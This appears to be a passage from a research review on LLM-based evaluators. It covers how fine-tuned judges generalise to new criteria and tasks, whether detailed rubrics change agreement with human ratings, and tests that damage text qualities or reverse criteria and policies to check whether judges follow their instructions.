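Even new questions of a familiar type can lower a judge's accuracy. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three open models to pick the correct one of two answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems. Nearly all the resulting judges were less accurate on new questions than on new answers to the training questions, although the criterion was still correctness. The largest judge lost the most accuracy. The judges may have partly learned the answers to the training questions, which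 would help them judge new answers to those questions but not to others. Results were similar for multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects.

Singh and colleagues trained judges on answers from older models, which got 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems right, and tested them on answers from newer models, which got 42% to 50% right. Every judge lost accuracy. A stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot, but unfamiliarity probably matters too, because judges trained on the newer answers also did worse on the older ones, with one exception. Retraining on newer answers raised accuracy on them by up to 7.6 percentage points.

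### New criteria and a new task

Mehri and Shwartz left one criterion out of training at a time. Their model had to choose the better of two outputs, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Its average accuracy was 50.6% before training, 68.8% after training on all 22 criteria, and 54.9% on a criterion left out of training. The gain on left-out criteria was therefore less than a quarter of the gain from training on all of them, even though the training data usually included other criteria from the same dataset.

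Accuracy varied widely around the average. It was 70.9% when Mehri and Shwartz held out the informativeness of replies to hate speech, but only 28.5% when they held out the offensiveness of such replies. The second result is far below chance, and reversing every verdict would have given 71.5%. The model had apparently learned something related to offensiveness but applied it in the wrong direction, which the instruction should have prevented. Mehri and Shwartz could not explain this result.

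Training on fewer but more similar criteria sometimes worked better. For a group of criteria related to hate speech, held-out accuracy rose from 56.4% to 60.3% when the training data came only from the rest of that group. For a mixed group that ranged from advice to commonsense reasoning, the same restriction lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 50.0%. This suggests that the model applied what it learned from similar judgments and didn't learn to follow instructions in general. But it was a small model from 2023, and almost two-thirds of its training pairs came from a single commonsense task.

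X-Eval, which is more than five times as large, did better. Liu, Shen and colleagues trained it on 14 criteria for dialogue and summaries, then tested it on 13 others, including two for a new task, describing restaurants and hotels from structured data. The table gives average Spearman correlations with human ratings. The untrained model is Flan-T5, which the team used as the base for X-Eval.

| Test | Untrained model | X-Eval | Gain from training | G-Eval with GPT-4 |
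|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained criteria, chat replies | 0.214 | 0.605 | 0.391 | 0.588 |
| Trained criteria, news summaries | 0.240 | 0.480 | 0.240 | 0.514 |
| New criteria, chat replies | 0.247 | 0.398 | 0.151 | 0.455 |
| New criteria, whole conversations | 0.395 | 0.485 | 0.090 | 0.573 |
| New task, descriptions from data | 0.225 | 0.303 | 0.078 | 0.269 |

Training helps less as the test data differs more from the training data. On chat replies, X-Eval scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on the criteria it had trained on but lower on new ones. It scored highest on the new task, but every evaluator did poorly there, and BARTScore's 0.263 was close to GPT-4's score. Training also lowered the correlation for flexibility (how well a chatbot copes with a range of topics and situations) from 0.424 to 0.324.

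X-Eval had an average correlation of 0.485 on whole conversations, a large improvement over the 0.030 of UniEval, which was trained on fixed questions.

### Prometheus on new rubrics

Kim and colleagues reported what looks like perfect transfer. The larger version of Prometheus, with 13 billion parameters, had a Pearson correlation of 0.861 with the intended scores on rubrics from its training set and 0.860 on new rubrics. But on three outside test sets, its correlation with GPT-4's scores was only about 0.47:

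| Evaluator | Prometheus's own test, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench | MT-Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 13B, before training | 0.450 | 0.211 | −0.020 | 0.265 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.860 | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.467 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.563 | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.422 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 0.743 | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.835 |

Prometheus still did much better than Llama 2 and beat GPT-3.5 on all three outside sets. Kim and colleagues suggest that it did worse on these sets than on its own test because their training requests are long and detailed, while the outside ones are short. The labels also differ. In Prometheus's own test, the correct score is the one GPT-4 was aiming for when it wrote the response. In the outside sets, it is the score GPT-4 gave another model's response, so GPT-4's high figures there show only that it agrees with its own scoring.

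People also scored 45 responses, each with its own rubric. Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with the human scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4's. This is better evidence because it uses human judgment as the standard. But the sample had no coding or mathematics tasks, and it included items from Prometheus's own test set.

### Specialized evaluators against general models

More recent evaluators train on a wider range of tasks. In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) set out to train an evaluator that could apply any rubric. They drew on 45 public sources, added rubrics where these were missing, and had DeepSeek-R1 write out its reasoning for each verdict. They kept about 14,000 examples in which DeepSeek-R1's verdict matched the existing label. The version of R3 in the table is built on Qwen3-14B, so comparing the R3 and Qwen3-14B columns shows the effect of the training.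 The table also includes the 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 2, the successor to Prometheus.

| Test | Prometheus 2 | Qwen3-14B | R3 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: which response is better (accuracy) | 71.6% | 88.7% | 89.6% | 91.8% |
| BBH: whether an answer is correct (accuracy) | 54.0% | 91.8% | 92.1% | 95.0% |
| XSUM summaries: faithfulness (accuracy) | 60.7% | 70.2% | 68.5% | 68.7% |
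| XSUM summaries: coherence (Kendall) | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| XSUM summaries: relevance (Kendall) | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| FeedbackBench: individual rubrics (Kendall) | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

Prometheus 2 came last on every test except FeedbackBench, where it came first, R3 came second and GPT-5 mini came last. FeedbackBench is the test split of the collection that Kim and colleagues built to train Prometheus. Only Prometheus 2 and R3 are known to have trained on data from that collection, and R3 used part of it.

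R3's training added little to Qwen3-14B and lowered its accuracy on faithfulness. That accuracy fell further in the smaller 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, from 75.9% to 66.7%. Qwen2.5-7B, an older model, gained much more, from 74.1% to 85.2% on RewardBench and from 59.9% to 81.1% on BBH. Much of these gains may come from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rather than from training with rubrics. In a version of R3 that used fewer resources, leaving the reasoning out of the training data lowered accuracy on RM-Bench, another test of comparisons, from 83.5% to 71.2%.

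Anugraha and colleagues argue that every test item requires R3 to generalise to an unseen rubric, because the rubrics belong to individual items, but their own templates don't support this. For comparisons, which made up 78% of the 14,000 training examples, R3 gets one of three stock rubrics, such as "Response 1 is the preferred choice over Response 2." This contains no criterion, so any criterion has to come from the task description. On BBH, the rubric's only criterion is that the answer should be correct. XSUM was a new dataset for R3 and tests particular qualities, but the criteria were familiar because R3's training sources included SummEval, which also has ratings for coherence and relevance.

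The other way to prepare an evaluator for new tasks is to train it on far more data. Vu and colleagues trained FLAMe on over five million human judgments from more than 100 tasks. According to Anugraha and colleagues, FLAMe generalised better to unfamiliar data and beat GPT-4 on tests of reward models. But such broad training data makes it harder to find a test that is really new. TIGERScore's prompt has no place for a criterion, so good results on unfamiliar tasks would not show that a user can change what it judges.

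RM-R1, another specialized evaluator from 2025, reached 91.4% on RewardBench in its best version, almost level with GPT-5 mini. That version has 32 billion parameters, though, and its developers designed it mainly to compare pairs of responses. This focus matters because a change of format alone can make a trained judge less reliable. In tests of judges for images and text, *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a judge trained on worked examples in other formats struggled with comparisons, even when judging the same qualities. A judge trained with reinforcement learning adapted much better.

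Specialized training can also weaken abilities that a model already has. In 2024 tests by Liu, Shi and colleagues, a larger version of Prometheus 2 picked the response that followed an instruction 65.2% of the time, compared with 70.3% for Mixtral, its general-purpose base model. Prometheus 2 was slightly better on natural pairs (83.0% to 80.5%) but far worse on pairs built to mislead judges (37.3% to 58.9%). OffsetBias, another specialized evaluator, outperformed its base model overall (80.7% to 62.1%). So the training data matter more than whether an evaluator is specialized.

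Strong general models now seem to transfer better than specialized evaluators. GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, beat R3 on five of the six tests above, although only barely on faithfulness. Gemini-3-Flash clearly beat two specialized evaluators on the story criteria discussed earlier. These comparisons put small open models against larger commercial ones, so they show which evaluator is better to use, not which training method is better. A specialized model still makes sense for a team that has ratings for its own task, can't send its texts to another company, or needs an evaluator that stays the same for years.

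### When an unseen criterion is familiar

A criterion left out of training can still closely resemble one that was included. Liu, Shen and colleagues trained X-Eval on engagingness and then tested it on interestingness, which is nearly the same criterion. They define engagingness as how far a reply keeps the conversation going, holds interest and stimulates an exchange of ideas or emotions, and interestingness as how far a reply stimulates engagement, thought or emotion and makes the user want to continue.

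The results suggest that evaluators scored interestingness much like engagingness. UniEval, which had also been trained on engagingness, had a correlation with human ratings of 0.435 on interestingness but only 0.051 on semantic appropriateness and 0.082 on understandability. A version of X-Eval trained without criterion definitions correlated better with human ratings of interestingness than the full version did (0.477 versus 0.421), so the definition seems to have been unnecessary.

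The count of 13 new criteria is also generous, because the team counted a criterion as new even if X-Eval had trained on it in a different task. One of the 13 is the naturalness of descriptions written from data, and X-Eval had trained on the naturalness of chat replies. Others, such as inquisitiveness and topic depth, are less similar to anything in the training set, so X-Eval's correlations of 0.497 and 0.583 on them are better evidence of transfer.

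An evaluator can do well on a held-out criterion without adapting to it if the criterion is nearly the same as one used in training. Suppose human ratings of engagingness and interestingness have a correlation of 0.9, and an evaluator's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with engagingness. If the evaluator's errors are unrelated to the difference between the two criteria, its scores will have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 with interestingness, even if it ignores the definition of interestingness.

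Kim and colleagues checked that their test rubrics were new by comparing them with the training rubrics using ROUGE-L. The overlap was low, but rubrics can share few words and still mean the same thing. This is a particular concern because the team had GPT-4 paraphrase the training rubrics to help Prometheus cope with different wordings.

The labels are a second problem, because they are the target scores GPT-4 was given when it wrote both the training and the test responses. When GPT-4 later scored the test responses, its scores were much further from those targets than Prometheus's were. Prometheus probably learned how GPT-4 writes for a target score of 2 or 4, since it is unlikely to interpret rubrics better than the model that wrote its training data. Even the version of Prometheus trained without rubrics did as well as GPT-4 on this test.

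General models avoid that problem, but outsiders rarely know what their training data contain. BBH and XSUM have been public for years, so part of GPT-5 mini's lead over R3 could come from having trained on them. Meng and Mao suspect that Qwen-32B did unusually well on SummEval for a similar reason. Their evidence is mixed, because QwQ-32B, which they place in the same family, did badly there. A model may also have trained on a benchmark's articles and summaries without the human ratings, which would help it less.

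### What a convincing test would hold out

None of these experiments leaves a whole language or profession out of training. Researchers could run such a test on hospital discharge letters, using an evaluator whose specialized training data contained no medical documents or medical criteria. Doctors and patients would write the criteria and score the letters, so that no language model sets the standard. The letters would come from systems whose writing the evaluator had not trained on. To include general models fairly, the researchers would collect the ratings after those models' training had ended and keep the ratings private until the test was over.

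The criteria should also conflict on some of the letters. A letter full of abbreviations may give a family doctor everything they need to continue treatment but be useless to the patient. If people score the same letters for both purposes, an evaluator that measures only general quality cannot match both sets of scores.

The researchers would then need to compare the evaluator's results with those from three baselines: the same evaluator with no criterion, the same evaluator with the most similar criterion from its training data, and the base model before specialized training. To find the most similar criterion, they could have people score a sample of letters on the new criterion and on several candidates, then choose the candidate whose scores agree most closely with the new criterion's. Suppose the evaluator's scores have a correlation of 0.55 with patients' scores when it is given their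 criterion and 0.52 when it is given the closest one from training. Only the difference of 0.03 would be evidence that it had adapted to what patients asked for.

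## Experiments that vary how much the evaluator is told

Researchers can test how much an evaluator's agreement with human ratings depends on its instructions by varying how much they tell it. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) gave several models the same texts with four different amounts of instruction.

At the lowest level, the score is the text's perplexity instead of a rating from the model. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log probability per token. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable, and counts as higher quality. The prompt includes the task but, unlike GPTScore's, no criterion, so a text gets the same score for fluency as for logic.

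The generic prompt is an instruction to rate the response's quality from 1 to 5. The next prompt adds the name of a criterion, such as "Logicality", without defining it. The full rubric adds a definition and a description of each score from the dataset's annotation guidelines. For the logicality of a story, a 1 means the story is full of absurdities and a 5 means it fully agrees with common sense. The judges had no reference answers, and each score is the average of 20 responses sampled from the judge.

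The texts came from eight datasets with human ratings on 34 criteria. The table shows average Pearson correlations with those ratings.

| Model | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Named criterion | Full rubric | Change from named criterion to full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 | +0.001 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 | +0.003 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 | +0.018 |
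| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 | −0.033 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 | +0.058 |
| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 | +0.052 |
| Prometheus 2 | 0.333 | – | – | 0.266 | – |

Naming the criterion raised the correlation by about 0.04 to 0.05 for every model tested this way except Mistral. The rest of the rubric added almost nothing to GPT-4 Turbo's correlation and lowered Phi-3's by 0.033. Only Llama 3 8B and Mistral gained more than 0.05 from it. Prometheus 2 was trained to apply rubrics, but its perplexity performed better than the scores it gave with a full rubric.

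With the generic prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the raters was 0.414, which is 88% of what it was with the full rubric. Most of the agreement it reached with the full rubric therefore didn't depend on being told which quality the raters had judged.

### Where detail helped and where perplexity did as well

The effect of detail depended on the dataset. These correlations are averages over models and criteria.

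| Dataset | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Named criterion | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheNextChapter (stories) | 0.275 | 0.193 | 0.273 | 0.340 |
| Hanna (stories) | 0.237 | 0.232 | 0.262 | 0.318 |
| Roscoe (step-by-step reasoning) | 0.159 | 0.294 | 0.349 | 0.392 |
| Topical-Chat (chat replies) | 0.189 | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.426 |
| OpinSummEval (summaries of reviews) | 0.179 | 0.316 | 0.342 | 0.328 |
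| InstruSum (summaries written to instructions) | 0.160 | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.153 |
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.408 | 0.345 | 0.369 | 0.376 |
| FLASK (knowledge and problem-solving) | 0.448 | 0.365 | 0.409 | 0.408 |

The full rubric helped with stories and reasoning. Stories had unusual criteria, such as surprise and empathy, and a well-written story can lack both, so a general sense of quality doesn't reliably predict them. On SummEval and FLASK, perplexity beat every prompt, and on InstruSum it matched the best one. The comparison probably understates perplexity's performance somewhat, since its results don't include GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest judge.

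Perplexity did best on the surface qualities of a text. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.430 for fluency and 0.731 for readability, compared with 0.312 and 0.341 for the full rubric. The rubric correlated better for naturalness, at 0.466 compared with 0.274 for perplexity.

FLASK's average is hard to trust because it includes a correlation of exactly 1.000 between perplexity and ratings of harmlessness. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that this may come from fine-tuning against harmful content. A tiny sample is a more likely explanation, since the correlation across only two texts is always 1 or −1 if they differ in both score and rating.

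For logical correctness, the choice of model mattered most. GPT-4 Turbo's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings, about twice that of Llama 3 70B (0.34) and Phi-3 (0.33). The other models mostly gave high scores to wrong solutions, and describing what earns a score of 1 doesn't help a model that can't recognize a wrong solution.

### Two readings of a small effect

GPT-4 Turbo's scoring may already reflect the raters' idea of quality, in which case a definition of coherence adds no information. Or the model may not be using the definition, and would give much the same scores with any rubric. Murugadoss and colleagues favour the first explanation, but their results fit both.

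Because the rubrics came from the human raters' own guidelines, these experiments may not show whether a judge follows its rubric. Suppose one judge applies a coherence rubric that happens to match its usual standard, while another has the same usual standard and ignores the rubric. Both give every summary the same score, so their correlations with the raters are identical, with or without the rubric. Distinguishing the two judges requires a rubric that conflicts with their usual standard, as in tests that reverse the criterion. Murugadoss and colleagues left contradictory instructions to future work.

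GPT-4 Turbo could have changed many of its scores when it received the full rubric, making as many worse as better, without changing their correlation with human ratings. If two sets of scores each have a correlation of r with human ratings, their correlation with each other can be anywhere between 2r² − 1 and 1. For r = 0.47, the lower limit is −0.56. Comparing the scores under the two prompts would show how much they changed, but the study compares each set only with human ratings.

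Noisy ratings could also hide a real effect of the instructions. On Topical-Chat, the three prompts produced nearly equal correlations, and Bavaresco and colleagues found that the raters in their version of that dataset hardly agreed with one another. If raters don't apply their guidelines consistently, a judge that does apply them may not correlate any better with their ratings.

Phi-3's result was lower with the full rubric, so it did not completely ignore the extra text. But a long prompt can change a model's scores even if the model doesn't apply the prompt's instructions.

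### Longer rubrics and rewritten ones

Research on grading students' work also gives mixed results for more detailed rubrics. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, gave four models a full rubric, a simplified one or none. Three of the models scored essays about as accurately with the simplified rubric as with the full one, and the fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, got worse as the detail increased. In *Grade Like a Human* (2024), finer rubrics improved grading on one set of student answers and worsened it on another. The paper attributes this difference to the first set's harder questions, which the models could not answer reliably without help.

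Developers may want a detailed rubric even if it doesn't raise agreement with people. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, uses a rubric that describes every score so that the developers would know what each one meant. It does so despite evidence that judges may agree better with people without such descriptions.

The content of the extra text seems to matter more than its length. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, edited only the judges' rubrics and compared the resulting scores with existing human ratings. Across essay scoring and instruction-following, examples and added context tended to raise agreement, while more complex rubrics tended to lower it. The effect also depended on the model. For one essay question, adding context and three scored examples raised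 GPT-4o's Kendall correlation with human ratings, averaged over five qualities, from 0.449 to 0.535. The same additions lowered the correlation for Llama 3.1 70B, which started higher, from 0.539 to 0.520.

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that an LLM judge agreed much less with human annotators when a language model had elaborated the criteria. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research requests, and nine annotators judged whether reports by three AI research agents met them. The team measured the judge's agreement with the annotators by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each type of verdict. Adding short examples in brackets after each criterion raised agreement on pass-or-fail verdicts by 0.012 to 0.028. When a language model expanded the criteria with qualifiers and more examples, agreement fell by about 0.20, for example from 0.760 to 0.564 on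 reports by Gemini's agent.

Sharma and colleagues think the expansion changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. A model might expand "names the correct dose" into "explains the correct dose clearly, with its timing and purpose". A leaflet that gives only the dose would pass the first version and fail the second. If the annotators used the original wording, as seems likely, a judge could agree with them less because it followed the new wording. The large drop is therefore better evidence that judges use their instructions than the small differences in Murugadoss and colleagues' experiment. However, wording matters more when judging a single item than when rating overall coherence.

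Having a model write the whole rubric also changes the scores. In *RubricRAG* (2026), scores from model-written rubrics had Spearman correlations of only 0.33 to 0.55 with scores from human-written ones. The best results came from showing the model human-written rubrics for similar requests.

No one appears to have repeated the four-level comparison with the models of late 2026. The closest experiment is in *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), which used a full rubric in every condition and changed its wording. The five judges included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Han and Kim split each rubric into clauses, found the ones the judges disagreed on most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify them without seeing any human ratings. As a control, they also had it clarify an equal number of other clauses. The table shows the results on SummEval.

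| Rubric | Agreement among judges (Krippendorff's alpha) | Agreement with experts (Kendall) |
|---|---|---|
| Original guidelines | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Whole rubric rewritten once | 0.570 | 0.501 |
| Most disputed clauses clarified | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses clarified | 0.572 | 0.516 |
| G-Eval's prompts | 0.541 | 0.506 |

Clarifying the disputed clauses clearly changed the judges' scores, bringing them closer to each other but hardly changing their agreement with the experts. Murugadoss and colleagues' figures leave open the possibility that scores can change in this way with little effect on agreement with people. Han and Kim point out that an editor without human ratings can't know which meaning of an unclear clause the raters had in mind. If "relevant" could mean either "covers the main points" or "leaves out minor ones", the editor can make every judge adopt the same meaning and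 still choose the wrong one.

The single rewrite did no harm here, unlike the expansion in *ResearchRubrics*, probably because Han and Kim told the editor not to add new ideas. On medical answers from HealthBench and on Topical-Chat, clarifying the disputed clauses had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

### Rubrics against direct comparison

On legal tasks, scoring answers with a detailed rubric worked less well than choosing the better answer. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 30 tasks and their expert-written rubrics from a private collection of legal work. Claude Opus 4.6 answered each task under prompts for excellent, good and intermediate work. For each task they took on, the 51 practising attorneys either scored three answers with the rubric or compared them in pairs. The study tested whether their verdicts recovered the intended order of quality.

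The rank correlation between the intended order and the attorneys' combined order averaged 0.908 over the tasks with comparisons and 0.150 with rubrics. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubrics. The correlations exaggerate how much the two methods differ in individual judgments, because combining many attorneys' verdicts turns a modest preference into a nearly perfect ranking. The share of individual pairs placed in the intended order, counting ties in rubric scores as half, differs less between the methods for attorneys, but differs greatly for some models.

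| Grader | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

GPT-5.4's rubric result is below chance largely because of penalties. Across the three levels from intermediate to excellent, it awarded an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points and deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0, for totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. The excellent answers therefore scored lowest. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 scored excellent answers above intermediate ones in 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing deductions made little difference to the attorneys' results. About three-quarters of comparisons between answers on a single rubric item were ties, so the items rarely separated the levels. The rubrics may also have left out qualities that attorneys notice.

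Answer length explains much of the advantage of comparisons. The higher-quality answer was longer in 99.3% of the attorneys' pairs, so a grader that always chose the longer answer would have beaten every grader in the table. Yang and colleagues replaced the weaker answer in 300 comparisons with a new version longer than the excellent one, then had attorneys repeat the comparisons. The share of verdicts for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

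If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for half of this drop, or 13.3 percentage points, which is about two-thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. Some of this length effect may reflect real quality, since a longer legal answer can cover more exceptions. The rewritten answers may also have improved in other ways.

The experiment also changes two things at once, because graders who compare answers have no rubric and don't have to give an absolute score. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a study that separates these factors. On 205 student scripts from four US law exams, GPT-5's scores correlated with the professors' grades at 0.66 to 0.80 without a rubric and 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric. With the rubric, comparing scripts in pairs was no better than scoring them.

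German law exams show a similar gain. When the model received both a grading scheme and a sample solution instead of neither, its agreement with human graders, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, rose from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. A professor's scheme lists the issues that earn points in a particular exam, which a model can't infer from a general idea of good writing, whereas a definition of coherence adds little to what the model has already learned. However, Nagl notes that the additions that helped GPT-5 on the German exams lowered GPT-5.1's agreement.

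## Experiments that reverse the criterion or damage one quality of the text

To test whether a judge uses its rubric, researchers need cases in which the correct verdict changes. They can damage one quality of the text and keep the criterion, or reverse the criterion and keep the text. Both designs test sensitivity, which is whether the verdict changes when the criterion or the quality it names changes. The better experiments also test invariance, which is whether the verdict stays the same when only irrelevant features change.

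### Damaging one quality at a time

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), Hu, Gao and colleagues first compared GPT-3.5's scores on SummEval with those of human experts. For most pairs of criteria, GPT-3.5's scores correlated more strongly with each other than the experts' scores did. Its scores for one criterion sometimes agreed better with the experts' scores for a different criterion than with their scores for the same one.

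To look for the cause, the team deliberately damaged texts. They arranged 11 aspects of quality in a tree, with overall quality at the top and readability and adequacy below it. Readability covers fluency, coherence and simplicity, and fluency includes grammaticality. Adequacy covers informativeness and faithfulness to the source. Faithfulness covers non-contradiction and non-hallucination, which means adding nothing that the source doesn't support. The team designed 18 kinds of damage, each targeting one aspect. They predicted that each kind should lower the scores for its target and for the aspects that contain it, without changing the other scores.

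GPT-4 wrote 1,000 good texts, including summaries and paraphrases, and damaged each in all 18 ways, following examples the researchers had written. Forty annotators checked a sample. When they had the most detailed definitions, their judgments matched 94.4% of the predictions.

One of the summaries begins, "Josh wants to buy a tablet and doesn't know which brand he should choose." In the misspelled version, Josh "wantts" a tablet and doesn't "kno" which brand. Misspellings should lower the scores for grammaticality, fluency, readability and overall quality. The facts are the same, so the scores for faithfulness and non-contradiction shouldn't change. But misspellings lowered GPT-3.5's average score for faithfulness by 0.69 and its score for non-contradiction by 1.22, a third of the fall for grammaticality. The table shows the average fall for five kinds of damage.

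| Damage | Target | Fluency | Coherence | Grammaticality | Non-contradiction | Non-hallucination | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | Grammaticality | 3.27 | 1.16 | 3.65 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | Non-contradiction | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.78 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 2.52 |
| Unsupported details | Non-hallucination | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1.18 | 2.17 | 0.23 |
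| Sentences in the wrong order | Coherence | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| A missing sentence | Informativeness | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

A misspelling can obscure a fact, so a small drop in the faithfulness score may be reasonable. The result in the second row is harder to defend. When a summary contradicted its source, GPT-3.5 lowered its scores for all 11 aspects by at least 2.5 points, including grammaticality, although a false sentence can be grammatical. Psychologists call this spillover a halo effect.

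GPT-3.5 also missed damage that it should have noticed. Putting a summary's sentences in the wrong order lowered the average coherence score by only 0.15, even though the damage can make a summary hard to follow. The damaged summary about Josh, for example, starts by saying that he will call Brian "to talk about it", before the reader knows what "it" is. Repetition lowered the fluency score by only 0.20, although the definition of fluency mentioned it. The human annotators tended to overlook repetition too.

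Hu and colleagues ran the same test on Prometheus and, with a fifth of the texts, on GPT-4. GPT-4 was more sensitive to damage in general than GPT-3.5, but it didn't separate the criteria better. It was better at noticing the intended damage but worse at leaving unrelated scores unchanged, especially after grammatical errors and contradictions. Prometheus did worst at both and hardly distinguished between criteria.

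Hu and colleagues tried telling the models to use only the stated criterion, having them list relevant errors before scoring, having them check their own evaluations, and giving them definitions of the other aspects for contrast. None of these remedies helped consistently. The same pattern appeared when the team left the criterion empty, so they conclude that the spillover comes from the models' default way of judging. That conclusion is reasonable for these three models, but they are all from 2023 or earlier.

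### Reversing the criterion

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept the text and changed the criterion. They took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, each with a criterion written by clinicians, and had Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B answer them. Mistral-7B then wrote a reversed version of each criterion, and Qwen2.5-7B judged each answer against both versions. An answer that passes one should fail the other, so every verdict should change, but only 16.8% changed for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's.

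When the verdict did not change, the judge had almost always failed the answer on both versions of the criterion (824 of 832 cases for Gemma and 646 of 677 for Llama). This would be a mistake if the two versions were "names the correct dose" and "does not name the correct dose", because every answer meets one of them. But if Mistral-7B reversed the first to "names an incorrect dose", an answer that mentions no dose meets neither, and the judge is right to fail it on both. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand to confirm that the meaning was reversed, but a pair like this could pass such a check.

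The judge also rarely passed an answer. The published counts imply that it failed at least 867 of Gemma's 1,000 answers on the original criteria and at least 867 on the reversed ones. A judge that answers "no" this often will have a low rate of change even if it reads every criterion. The experiment therefore shows that this judge is poor, but not that it ignores the criterion.

In a second experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion the same and had Mistral-7B write one response meant to meet it and one meant to violate it, which produced 493 usable pairs. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, got both right in 186 pairs (37.7%) and both wrong in 88 (17.8%), and gave the same verdict to both responses in the other 219. Overall, it passed 59% of the responses that should have passed and failed 60% of those that should have failed. Random guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs, so the judge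 did slightly better than chance. Some of the errors may be Mistral-7B's, since a small model may fail to write a medical answer to a clinician's specification.

In a third experiment, the team trained PubMedBERT, a small language model, to predict Qwen2.5-7B's verdict from the wording of the criterion alone, without the conversation or the answer. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on passes and its accuracy on fails, was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers. Always predicting the more common verdict would score 0.5. The verdicts on ResearchRubrics were also predictable above chance. Criteria containing words such as "fails" and "not" were more likely to lead to a fail.

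This result doesn't necessarily count against the judge, because a perfect judge's verdicts would also be predictable if some criteria were easier to meet than others. Suppose half the criteria are easy and 90% of answers meet them, while the other half are hard and only 10% do. A program that could tell easy criteria from hard ones would predict a perfect judge's verdicts with 90% accuracy without reading any answers. Bagaria and colleagues recognise that differences in difficulty could explain the result, which is why they ran the two reversal experiments. A more direct check would be to have clinicians judge the same answers and see whether their verdicts are less predictable than the judge's.

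### Making a safety policy stricter or more lenient

A test of safety judges produced much larger changes, and in the right direction. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), Weng, Feng and Xie gave judges records of what AI agents had done and a written policy, and asked whether the behaviour was safe or unsafe. The policy had a strict and a lenient version, which covered the same six categories of risk. For instance, the strict version counted any sharing of user data as unsafe unless the user had authorised that exact recipient. The lenient version counted it as unsafe only if there was clear evidence that the user had not authorised the recipient or that the sharing had caused significant harm.

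The table gives the share of verdicts that changed between the two policies, on 200 records per judge. It also gives the changes from rewording a policy without altering its meaning, after subtracting those that occurred when the judge received the same prompt again.

| Judge | Strict to lenient: all records | Records with agreed human labels | Records with differing human labels | Rewording, above repeat noise | Moving exceptions, above repeat noise |
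|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 68.0% | 78.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 58.7% | 70.0% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | – | – | −0.8% | −0.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 35.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 31.3% | 34.0% | 3.6% | 6.4% |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed between the strict and lenient policies, 515 went from unsafe to safe. A judge that ignored the policy could not produce this pattern. However, the strict policy also includes an instruction to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, and the lenient one includes an instruction to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. A judge could change its verdicts in the right direction by following only that instruction, without applying the different thresholds for each kind of risk.

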